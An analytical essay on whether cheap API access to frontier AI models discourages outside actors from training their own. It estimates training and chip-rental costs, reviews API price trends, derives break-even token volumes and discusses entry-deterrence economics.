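# How cheap API access to frontier models affects the incentive to train them independently

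## Renting a frontier model or training one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models and sell access to them. Every other company, government, university or public body is an outside actor, which can pay for access or try to train its own model. Cheap access seems likely to make most of them rent, since few organisations will spend a fortune to build what they can hire for a small fee. If so, the low prices that spread AI among users would also limit the number of independent developers. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what outside actors want and what they could build.

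### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During pre-training, the first stage and usually the one that uses the most computing power, a computer has the model guess the next word in text from a huge dataset and adjusts the weights after the guesses. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes this stage as the source of generally applicable knowledge and skills. Developers can then train the model further for particular behaviour or tasks. They call this post-training, or fine-tuning when it adapts a model to one task or set of examples.

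Inference means running a finished model to produce output from text. Developers must spend a large sum on training before anyone knows how good the model will be. Each use of the finished model costs little, and sellers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Even when the weights are free, users need hardware that can run the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI made public in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, too many to run on a researcher's own computer. Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, told Shevlane that just running it would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A customer who pays a laboratory by the token is therefore renting both the trained model and the chips that run it.

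### From a subscription to an own model

Several arrangements lie between using a chatbot and building a rival to it. Each step down the table costs more to start and gives the outside actor more control.

| Option | What the outside actor pays for | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | A finished product, such as ChatGPT | Its own questions and instructions |
| API access | Each token in and out | The product it builds around the model |
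| Fine-tuning through an API | A short training run on its own examples, then tokens | Part of the model's behaviour, while the developer keeps the weights |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Chips and engineers, for adaptation and for inference | A permanent copy of the weights |
| Pre-training on rented or owned chips | Chips, data and research staff for the whole process | Every stage, from the choice of data onwards |

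An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send text to a model on someone else's computers and receive the output, but the customer can't see what happens in between. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system with a hidden procedure between input and output, which may contain one or more language models and steps before and after them. The developer can change any part of this procedure. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, one member complained that unannounced API updates had broken their workflows.

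Fine-tuning through an API gives customers back some of that control. According to Shevlane, from December 2021 GPT-3 customers could upload a labelled dataset, have OpenAI's servers train the model on it, and use the result through the same interface. An open-weight model gives them more control, because its developer publishes the complete weights and enough code to run them on any input. Anyone with suitable hardware can then keep a copy, alter it and go on using it whatever the developer does next.

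The table orders the options by entry cost, but heavy use can change that order, so whether API access is cheap depends on the volume of use. A forum member in *Open AI in the Wild* estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API provider. That estimate excludes the price of the hardware, and members of the same forum lamented that open models generally lagged behind proprietary ones in general capability.

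### Renting a model and renting chips

Renting a model and renting computing time from a cloud company are both sometimes called "access to AI", but they can have opposite effects on training. A rented model is a substitute for training one, so customers have less reason to build their own as it gets cheaper. Training requires computing time, so more people can afford to train a model when the price of renting chips falls.

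Companies that sell computing can gain from independent training, and Google has supported it with free computing. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for fear of misuse. Leahy, then a student, tried to reproduce it using free Google cloud computing that he valued at about $43,000. Two graduate students at Brown University, using free Google computing that they valued at $500,000, published a full-size replica that August, before OpenAI had released its own. One of them told Shevlane that Google had a commercial motive, since papers about large models trained on its chips advertised the chips. Google might also gain repeat business, because engineers have to tailor a large model's training code to particular hardware, and anyone continuing the work will find it easiest to stay with the same supplier.

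NVIDIA, which makes the rival chips, published code that month for training a GPT-2-like model called Megatron but withheld the trained weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. NVIDIA would also have had a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because the code helped people train on its hardware, whereas a finished model might have let some of them skip training and lost NVIDIA their business. This example of the substitution claim involves free weights, but paid access to a capable model could remove the same demand for chips.

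Renting out models competes only partly with renting out computing power for training, because rented models also run on chips. Microsoft rents out computing power, and in September 2020 it also licensed GPT-3 for use in its own products (OpenAI, 2020). A company in that position can earn money whether its customers rent a model or train their own.

### The claim to be tested

A little arithmetic makes the claim more exact. Suppose that a capability is worth V to an outside actor, that control over its own model is worth a further K, that training and running such a model would cost C, and that the bill for the same use through an API would be P. If nobody sells access, training pays when

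V + K > C.

Once access is on sale for less than V, the actor has to compare training with renting. Training now pays only when V + K − C is greater than V − P, which comes to

K + P > C.

When a company can rent a capability, the capability's value no longer affects the choice between renting and training. Suppose a company values a capability at $50 million and could train a model for $20 million. If it couldn't buy access, it would train. If a laboratory offers the same capability for $1 million, training makes sense only if control is worth more than $19 million to the company. These figures are invented, and the real ones vary enormously. Each further cut in the price of access, P, raises that threshold, while cheaper chips lower it by reducing the cost of training, C.

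This calculation makes training look more attractive to an outside actor than it is, because it treats the actor's own model as equal to the rented one. A team's first model would probably be worse, and that shortfall should be counted as a cost of training.

The claim that cheap API access discourages independent training also assumes that the actor could train a frontier model at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which models how capabilities spread from rich developers to poorer ones, notes that APIs give actors with little computing power capabilities otherwise out of their reach. These actors were not going to train a frontier model anyway, so a laboratory could have a million customers without discouraging any of them from building one. The claim applies only to the few actors with the money and staff to try.

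### Users, would-be sellers and governments

Most outside actors want only the capability. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, the early customers included the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit, none of which needed to own a language model to put one in a product. For users like these, K is small and the claim is most plausible. Fortune (2025) describes one exception, a financial company that might not want its customers' data to leave its own infrastructure. But the company could run an open-weight model on that infrastructure without doing any pre-training.

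A company that wants to sell access to a model cannot earn that revenue by renting someone else's. For such a company, the price P is roughly the most it can charge for an equivalent service, so cheap access can still deter it by making the market look unprofitable. Visible customers, however, may attract entrants. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel both trained GPT-3-like models and charged for access through their own APIs, with usage rules very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use linked to OpenAI's charter in many places where they gave AI21's own name. In his view, OpenAI had shown that selling this kind of access could be a viable business.

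Governments often want control, and for them K may be so large that the price of tokens hardly matters. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a preprint on open-weight models and state use of AI, reports that an agreement between OpenAI and the US Department of War keeps the department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, off OpenAI's commercial API. Yet the government can run the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 on classified networks without negotiating a usage policy. As with the bank, wanting control does not by itself lead a government to train its own model.

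Some governments and their citizens cannot buy API access at any official price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, reports that providers close their APIs to certain regions for legal and security reasons, and gives China as an example. A low list price cannot discourage training among customers the provider refuses to serve, and the refusal may well encourage it. The difference between renting models and renting chips also matters in diplomacy, because giving a country computing power provides a means of training, while giving it access to a model removes one reason to train. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, treat the sharing of resources, access and profits between countries as separate approaches.

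### Early forms of the claim

In its June 2020 announcement of the API, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. The income would pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have benefited from published weights. And a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off users who misuse it. OpenAI later quoted the arguments about income and misuse in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The argument about size comes closest to the claim that API access substitutes for training a model, but the smaller firms it mentions would otherwise have gone without such a model. OpenAI did not present the API as a way to hold off competitors, and although it may have had unstated motives, the announcement is not evidence of them.

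*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out a theory of API access, proposing that developers let people use an AI system without giving them enough information to recreate it. The paper divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. For example, a developer might cap the number of queries so that nobody can collect enough outputs to train an imitation.

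Structured access is meant to prevent misuse, but it also affects the ability to train models independently, because a model is harder to copy when users cannot see its weights. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) similarly notes that API-only access may make private models harder for researchers to replicate and improve. Neither this paper nor Shevlane's work argues that good access will make users lose the desire to build their own models. Shevlane addresses the objection that his scheme concentrates power in the hands of developers. He answers that governments or other outside bodies could set the rules of access, and adds that distributing software gives people freedom to use it but no say over how others use it.

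His thesis comes closer to a claim about incentives, but it attributes renting to the expense of training. It describes a "compute moat": training a model like GPT-3 costs so much that most people cannot replicate it and have to use the API. On this account, cheap access need not have discouraged anyone from training. Either cause could leave many people renting and few training, so it is hard to tell them apart by counting customers and developers.

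A second argument in the thesis does describe API access substituting for a model of one's own. Shevlane calls GPT-3 "pliable", meaning that a user can fit it to a task with little effort, often by writing an instruction and a few examples. Engineers working with earlier models had a greater need for a local copy they could adapt. As models become easier to adapt remotely, one reason for having one's own weakens. This suggests that better models could discourage independent training even if access became no cheaper.

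In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of the structured-access proposal, Shevlane advised university researchers to study the laboratories' models through deeper forms of access. They had fallen behind industry in computing power, he wrote, and there was plenty of science for them to do "without academics needing to build large models themselves". Leahy, however, wanted an open version of GPT-3 so that researchers with few resources could examine its inner workings. EleutherAI set about training one, partly because the GPT-3 API withheld the weights.

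### No model, a specialised model or a frontier model

"Cheap access discourages training" can mean that an outside actor trains nothing, trains only a specialised model, or doesn't train a frontier model but may train others. Evidence for one reading may give no support to another.

Shevlane's comparison of QANTA and GPT-3 shows how much more work it takes to build a general model than a specialised one. Five authors from a few universities built QANTA, a 2014 research model, solely to answer quiz questions. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, all at OpenAI, who pre-trained the model on a dataset more than 20,000 times larger than QANTA's and tested it on a wide variety of tasks. GPT-3 did better on some sets of trivia questions than models trained for the purpose, so a customer who needed trivia answers might reasonably have rented it instead of using a specialised model. But it generally did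 worse in reading comprehension than models fine-tuned for the task, so a specialised model was still worth having for that. Members of the forum in *Open AI in the Wild* similarly report that, among more recent systems, open models can beat proprietary ones in niche tasks while lagging in general ability.

Evidence that cheap API access discourages independent frontier training would be an organization that had the means to pre-train a frontier model but decided against it because it could buy access to one. Such cases are hard to find, since companies seldom announce the projects they chose not to begin. A company that replaces its own text classifier with an API does not show this effect, because it was never going to compete with OpenAI. A software company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own product is not a counterexample either, because it left the most expensive stage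 of training to others and may be renting a frontier model for the rest of its work.

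## What training costs, what access costs and where they break even

Whether an outside actor does better to train its own model or rent access to one depends on how the training cost, C, compares with the API bill, P. Laboratories rarely publish what a model cost them, but anyone can estimate one large item, the cost of computing time for the final training run, from the size of the run, the speed of the chips and their hourly rental price.

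### The final training run

Suppose that a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. An H100, a widely rented NVIDIA chip, can in theory carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If it manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

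or about 347 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $0.7 billion.

Halving the number of operations would halve the estimated cost, while a cluster that achieved 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would raise it by a third. Smaller models are far cheaper to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and offers a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. On the same assumptions, those runs would cost about $6 million and $56 million. Many companies could afford to train a model of either size, but by late 2026 it would be well behind the frontier.

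Two dollars an hour was a reasonable price for renting an H100 at the beginning of 2026 but a low one by the autumn. Most large rentals are private contracts, so posted prices are only a rough guide. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing each month to find the contract price. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most AI models run on.) Another price tracker, Silicon Data, had the H100 rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to the Russian news article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026).

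Customers who want to stop at any hour pay more. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the specialist cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $6.88 on demand that month and $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time, as IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* records. The same 347 million hours would therefore cost very different sums:

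| Kind of rental | Price per H100-hour | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.00 | $0.69 billion |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.82 billion |
| Nebius on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $1.56 billion |
| AWS prepaid blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $2.07 billion |
| AWS on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $2.39 billion |

The lower rows overstate an outside actor's costs, because nobody would pay the list price for a cluster this large. But the top row is out of date, and $0.8 billion to $1 billion is a fairer estimate for 2026.

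Newer chips do not necessarily make the run cheaper. From October, Nebius charged $8.50 an hour for NVIDIA's next-generation B200, 1.9 times its price for an H100. A B200 therefore saves money only if it does more than 1.9 times as much useful work per hour. SemiAnalysis found that the H100 was still the best value for some training work.

### Experiments, staff and successor models

Before the final training run, researchers have to test data mixtures, model designs and training methods, often at considerable scale, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Epoch AI finds that most of what AI laboratories spend on computing goes to these experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, Chinese companies that can study what the leaders have published, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A newcomer with no experience of training at this scale is unlikely to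 need fewer experiments.

Staff cost less than computing. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If an outside actor spent $0.8 billion on the final run and another $0.8 billion on experiments, and employed 300 researchers for two years at $350,000 a year each, it would spend $1.8 billion before paying for data licences or for people to write examples and grade the model's outputs.

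The accounts of existing developers suggest that this is modest. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), a blog post relaying Epoch AI's estimates, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on computing. Those sums include the computing used to serve Anthropic's customers, so they overstate the cost of development. They are also uncertain, because Epoch AI worked from press reports of Anthropic's own projections of $4.5 billion in revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation.

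Training one frontier model costs perhaps a few billion dollars, but an outside actor that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for a series of them, each more expensive than the last. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and was growing fourfold a year. An actor that matched Anthropic's spending in 2023 would have needed about ninety times as much, at an annual rate, to match it in late 2026. OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

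### What renting chips changes

Renting removes the need to own a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Our illustrative run of 347 million chip-hours needs a good deal less than that. A researcher at Epoch AI, commenting on the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, noted that recent large runs often took up to 90 days. Finishing our run in 90 days would take about 161,000 H100s, which would cost $3.2 billion to buy at an assumed $20,000 each, without buildings or power.

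Renting the chips only for the hours used would replace that investment with a bill of about $0.8 billion. But the owner of the chips has to recover what it paid for them and make a profit, and in 2026 it could insist on a long contract. SemiAnalysis reports that most specialist cloud companies wanted customers to commit for at least a year and preferred two or three. A one-year contract for 161,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour comes to $3.3 billion, four times the cost of the run. The actor could use the other nine months for experiments or for running the finished model, but it would owe the money even if the model turned out badly.

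A company that wants to train its own model might not find the chips. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of just 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and found that half the providers it asked were sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI laboratories dominated the market for four- or five-year contracts, which covered clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 or more of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips. Smaller customers who wanted long contracts were agreeing to pay over 20% in advance.

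SemiAnalysis helps to arrange such rentals and sells data about them, so it is well informed but also stands to gain from an active market. Other trackers also show prices rising, though they differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the data company Ornn, reports that rental prices have risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, but that group mixes the H100 with cheaper models.

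Part of the demand behind these prices came from API access itself. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools, AI agents that carry out long tasks, image and video generation, and the use of open-weight models. Laboratories also kept older chips off the market by renewing their contracts for them. When access is so attractive that people use it heavily, the laboratories need more chips to serve them, and anyone who wants to rent chips for training has to outbid the laboratories. Access can therefore discourage training by raising C as well as by lowering P. It is unclear how much of the price rise came from demand for access, since the laboratories also rent chips to train their own models.

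### What API access costs

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, found list prices for API access ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. Sellers charge more for output than for input, and analysts often combine the two prices into one by assuming three input tokens for each output token. In September 2026, according to the trade news site Forkast, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, or $20 combined. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.75 and $3.75, or $1.50 combined, at an introductory rate due to double in January 2027.

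Many customers pay less than the combined price. Sellers charge less for text that their computers have recently processed, such as a long document that a software agent may send to a model hundreds of times. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut its charge for rereading such text from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, and estimated that typical customers would save about 25%. Large buyers also negotiate private discounts.

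Everyone who measures the price of a given level of capability finds that it falls, at least per token, but estimates of the decline over a year range from less than 50% to 99.9%. The estimates differ in what they count as the same product.

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a well-known model's score on a test over time. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions for $0.12 per million tokens. In Epoch AI's fitted trend, the price of matching that score fell by a factor of 40 each year. For other scores and tests, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI doubted whether they would persist.

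Prices per token can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. Reasoning models generate long intermediate working before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the price of running a whole test by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute the difference between their result and Epoch AI's to the change of unit, the later period and a much larger sample of models.

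Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured price changes across the whole market, including models that cost more than equally capable ones. He estimated each model's capability from many tests and used a regression to compare the prices of equally capable models in different months. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from sellers launching more capable models at about the price of older ones. The price at equal capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

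| Measure | What stays the same | Models counted | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | A score on one test | The cheapest that reach it | About three years to early 2025 | To between 1/9 and 1/900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per test run | A score on one test | Those with the best scores for their price | April 2024 to November 2025 | To between 1/5 and 1/10 |
| Zhu, per token | Capability estimated from many tests | All benchmarked models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% |
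| Zhu, per completed task | The same, adjusted for tokens used | Those with token counts | The same months or fewer | Not established |

The last row does not show that the price of completing a task has stopped falling. Zhu had only one set of token counts, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models in an Epoch AI study of the cheapest models at each level of ability. Based on that study, Epoch AI's September 2026 headline said that the price of AI was falling to a thirteenth of its previous level each year. Zhu says his data cannot test that claim.

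An outside actor that needs a fixed capability, such as sorting customer emails, can switch to the cheapest model that has it, so Epoch AI's first measure or Gundlach's best reflects the price changes it faces. Zhu's index better reflects those faced by an actor that stays with mid-market or premium models. But the inclusion of expensive models in his index doesn't explain the whole gap between it and the other measures, because even the cheapest models above his two capability thresholds fell in price by only 37% and 57% a year. Price declines may also have slowed after the very steep falls of 2023 and 2024.

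### Last year's capability and the current frontier

The newest models are still not cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on their tests rose threefold to eighteenfold each year, because the models grew larger and did more reasoning. A customer who always bought the best available model therefore faced a growing bill, even though the price of reaching a given score fell every year.

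Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that these bills don't represent a loss of value, because the cost per task has risen as models complete longer tasks. On tasks of a length at which a frontier model succeeds half the time, the model costs about 3% of what a person would, and that share has not increased. Frontier access may therefore be cheaper than an employee even when it costs more than last year's model.

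Whether to train a model depends on the level of capability needed. If last year's level is enough, API access is cheap and getting cheaper, but so is training, because the run is smaller and others have already worked out the methods. An actor that needs frontier capability would save a larger API bill by training its own model, but would also pay more to develop it. It makes no sense to compare the falling price of old capability with the rising cost of a new frontier model, though these are the two figures most often in the news.

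It also matters why prices fell, because better chips and more efficient software make any model cheaper to run, including the outside actor's own, while competition reduces only sellers' margins. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that more efficient algorithms accounted for the largest part of the fall in 2024 and 2025, and that these alone cut costs to about a third each year. They estimated this by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose prices stay close to the cost of the chips. In principle, then, anyone who trained a model and kept up with the methods could have had much of the saving that renters got.

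### The break-even volume

These costs can now go into the comparison between training and renting. Let Q be the number of tokens that an outside actor will use over the life of its model. Let p be the API price per token, c the cost per token of running its own model, and F the cost of developing that model. The actor's own model may also be weaker than the one it could rent, so let g be the value lost on each token. Renting costs Qp. Training costs F + Qc, and the user also loses Qg. Leaving aside any value of control, training is cheaper when

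Qp > F + Qc + Qg,

which rearranges to

Q(p − c − g) > F.

A user with its own model saves p − c − g on each token. Total savings must exceed the development cost, F, so the break-even volume is F ÷ (p − c − g) tokens.

As an illustration, suppose F is $1 billion, c is $3 per million tokens, and the actor's model is as good as the rented one, so g is zero. This value of F favors training, because it covers little more than the final run at 2026 prices. If API access costs $10 per million tokens, the actor saves $7 on each million and breaks even at about 143 trillion tokens. If access costs half as much, the actor saves only $2 per million and breaks even at 500 trillion tokens, three and a half times the volume.

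These are very large volumes. SemiAnalysis, whose staff use AI heavily, reported consuming billions of tokens in a week at about $5 per million. At 10 billion tokens a week, a firm would take around 960 years to reach 500 trillion. For training to break even, the actor would have to expect API bills of $1.4 billion over the model's life in the first case and $2.5 billion in the second. Only a handful of companies could have bills that large. For everyone else, API access is the better choice on cost alone, whatever happens to API prices.

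The result is very sensitive to g. With access at $5, a quality loss worth $1 per million tokens doubles the break-even volume to 1,000 trillion, and with a loss of $2 training doesn't break even at any volume. A g of zero is optimistic for an outside actor. Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the difference by using cleverer methods or copying the leaders' methods, though it says the evidence is limited.

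The running cost, c, also depends on how busy the actor can keep its chips. A seller of API access can keep its chips busy for more of the day because it serves customers in many time zones. A company with its own model may have to rent enough chips for its busiest hour and leave many of them idle at night. If its chips are half as busy as the $3 estimate assumed, c rises to $6, and training can still pay off when access costs $10 but not when it costs $5. Someone who adapts an open-weight model faces the same running costs but avoids most of F, which is why the forum member processing tokens at home could save money on only 8 billion tokens.

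An actor that values control can add that value, K, to the left-hand side of the condition. If access costs $10 per million tokens and the actor uses 10 trillion tokens, training its own model saves $70 million in running costs, so control would have to be worth more than $930 million to justify doing so.

### The effect of a shorter life

Software does not wear out, but a model loses its value when a better one costs about the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by mid-November Epoch AI had tested its successor, Fable 5.2. The shorter the life of the actor's own model, the faster the actor has to use it to recover the development cost:

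| Useful life | Tokens a day to break even, access at $10 | Tokens a day to break even, access at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 196 billion | 685 billion |
| One year | 391 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Six months | 783 billion | 2.7 trillion |

These figures use the same illustrative values as before and assume a constant price of access. If the price falls while the model is in use, the actor saves less on later tokens. Suppose access starts at $10 per million tokens and falls to $6 in the second year, in line with Zhu's 40%. With equal use in both years and no change in running costs, the average saving is $5 per million tokens, and the break-even volume rises from 143 trillion to 200 trillion tokens. If running costs also fall by 40%, the break-even volume rises only to 179 trillion.

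A user who would have upgraded to each new frontier model gets no such price cut. The model they could rent improves while their own stays the same, which makes g larger. The newcomer can keep up by training a successor, but then it pays a new F. Fast progress at the laboratories therefore reduces the return on a model trained outside them, even in a year when API prices don't change.

Renting is also safer, since the actor can stop buying tokens next month but cannot recover what it has spent on a failed model. If the project has an even chance of failing completely, the expected saving is half as large and the break-even volume is twice as high. An actor may therefore prefer to rent even when it expects to use somewhat more than the break-even volume, particularly if it thinks prices will fall.

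But prices can also rise. The Gemini 3.8 Flash rate was a temporary offer, and a subscription priced below cost may not last either. A forecast of p has to cover the model's whole life, and an actor that bases its forecast on today's promotional price may rent when training would have been better.

### Why a would-be seller needs a different calculation

The formula fits users because training their own model saves them the API bill, and a hospital group or a bank has some idea of how many tokens it will need. If the price of access later collapses, the organization will wish it had used the API instead, but it will still have a working model and can switch if the API is now cheaper.

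For a would-be seller, p is income instead, less a discount if its model is weaker, and Q is its sales. Those sales are uncertain because it has to win customers who have already built software around established laboratories' models. Suppose it spends $1 billion on development, has running costs of $3 per million tokens and sells 143 trillion tokens at $10 per million. It takes in $1.43 billion, spends $0.43 billion on running the model and just recovers its investment. If the market price drops to $5 and sales stay the same, it takes in $0.71 billion and loses about $0.7 billion overall.

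Cheaper access may bring in more customers, and a seller that sold three and a half times as many tokens at $5 would break even again. Demand has grown fast enough that an entrant might still expect a profitable market as prices fall. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter. But the entrant's profit depends on the price after it enters, which established sellers can change in response.

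## Why a developer might sell access cheaply to discourage rivals

Established sellers can discourage newcomers by making it unprofitable to compete with them, which economists call entry deterrence. The best-known methods are limit pricing, in which a seller charges so little that a newcomer could not recover its costs, and predatory pricing, in which it accepts losses until a rival gives up and then raises its price again.

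A working paper from the FTC, a US agency that enforces competition law, treats both as classic strategies and discusses at length whether a potential rival would believe the threat. A low price today won't deter a rival that expects the seller to back down later. Building spare capacity in advance can make the threat believable, as in a model by the economist Michael Spence that the paper discusses. A seller with idle capacity can serve more customers at little extra cost, so it will probably cut its price rather than lose them. Chips were scarce in 2026, so the laboratories' threat was weak by that standard.

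### Gallini's argument

Gallini (1984) argued in *Deterrence by market sharing* that an established firm may license its technology to a potential competitor to give it less reason to develop its own. The firm gives up part of its market, but it may lose less than it would to a competitor with an independent and possibly better technology.

Suppose an outside actor would gain 10 from its own model and training would cost 6, for a net gain of 4. The seller earns 20 if the outsider stays out and 12 if it competes. The seller can offer access on terms worth 4.5 to the outsider. The outsider accepts because 4.5 is more than 4, and the seller keeps 15.5 instead of 12.

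Any deal worth between 4 and 8 to the outsider would suit both sides. Both can gain because a deal saves them the expense of training a second model. If they competed, they would earn 22 between them and spend 6 of that on training, leaving 16. With a deal, they have 20 to share.

The terms depend heavily on the cost of training:

| Cost of training | Outsider's net gain from training | Seller's best choice | Seller keeps |
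|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Let the outsider compete | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | Offer a deal worth 4.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 1 | Offer a deal worth just over 1 | Almost 19 |
| 11 | None | Offer nothing | 20 |

If training is very cheap, the seller would have to give up more to deter an outsider from training its own model than it would lose to the new competition. As training gets more expensive, the outsider will accept less generous terms, and once it can't afford to train, the seller no longer needs to keep access cheap to deter it. Most customers that want a model only for their own use already can't afford to train one. Since frontier training keeps getting more expensive, one would expect most outsiders' terms to get worse if deterrence were the main reason for low API prices.

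Licensing need not reduce research overall. In *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, Gallini and Winter (1985) point out that it can replace inefficient methods of production and prevent wasteful research. They also find that the possibility of licensing encourages research in some markets with two firms. In the example above, the 6 saved on training is a real saving if the second model would have done much the same as the first. But customers lose a competing supplier, and the calculation leaves out the value of that competition to them.

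### Several sellers and many customers

The example has one seller, but several laboratories sell access to frontier models. Suppose four equal laboratories shared the 20 and a newcomer would take 2 from each. None of them would give up 4.5 to save 2, and each would prefer that another made the concession. They could split the cost, but competitors that agreed to exclude a newcomer would risk an antitrust case.

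When several firms sell similar technology, one may license to a rival even if it doesn't hope to deter that rival. Arora and Fosfuri (1999) observe in *Licensing the Market for Technology* that established firms in technology industries often license to potential competitors. Refusing loses the fee and achieves little if the rival can get something similar elsewhere.

A low list price is also an expensive way to deter a few capable outsiders, because every customer gets it. If nine other customers of the same size, none of whom had considered training a model, also received terms worth 4.5 each, the seller would spend 45 in total to protect 8. A private contract avoids this problem, so deterrent deals, if there are any, are more likely to be in large buyers' negotiated discounts than in a price list.

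API access is also narrower than the kind of licence Gallini had in mind. It lets a customer sell products built on the model, which may be all an application company wants, but a company that wanted to sell models would need a much broader licence.

### Low prices without deterrence

Competition and falling costs can lower API prices even when sellers aren't trying to deter rivals. A seller may also charge a low price now to gain customers who will pay later.

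Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this pursuit of customers over two periods in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In the first period, a single developer charges a high or low fee per unit of use and chooses how open its model is, meaning how much information and how many tools it provides to help others adapt the model. A customer builds an application on it. In the second period, another developer offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the customer chooses between them.

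Using a model teaches the customer how to adapt it. Let Q be the amount of use in the first period, k the strength of this learning and η the openness of the first developer's model. If the customer stays, experience divides its cost of adapting the model again by 1 + kQ. If it leaves, it can reuse some of what the first developer published, which divides the cost of adapting the competitor's model by 1 + η. When both developers charge the low fee and make their second-period models equally open, the customer stays if

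kQ ≥ η.

When learning is weak, the first developer charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the customer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the high fee but publishes less to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, it charges the low fee from the start. The customer then uses the model more, learns more about it and stays, even though the developer publishes more than before.

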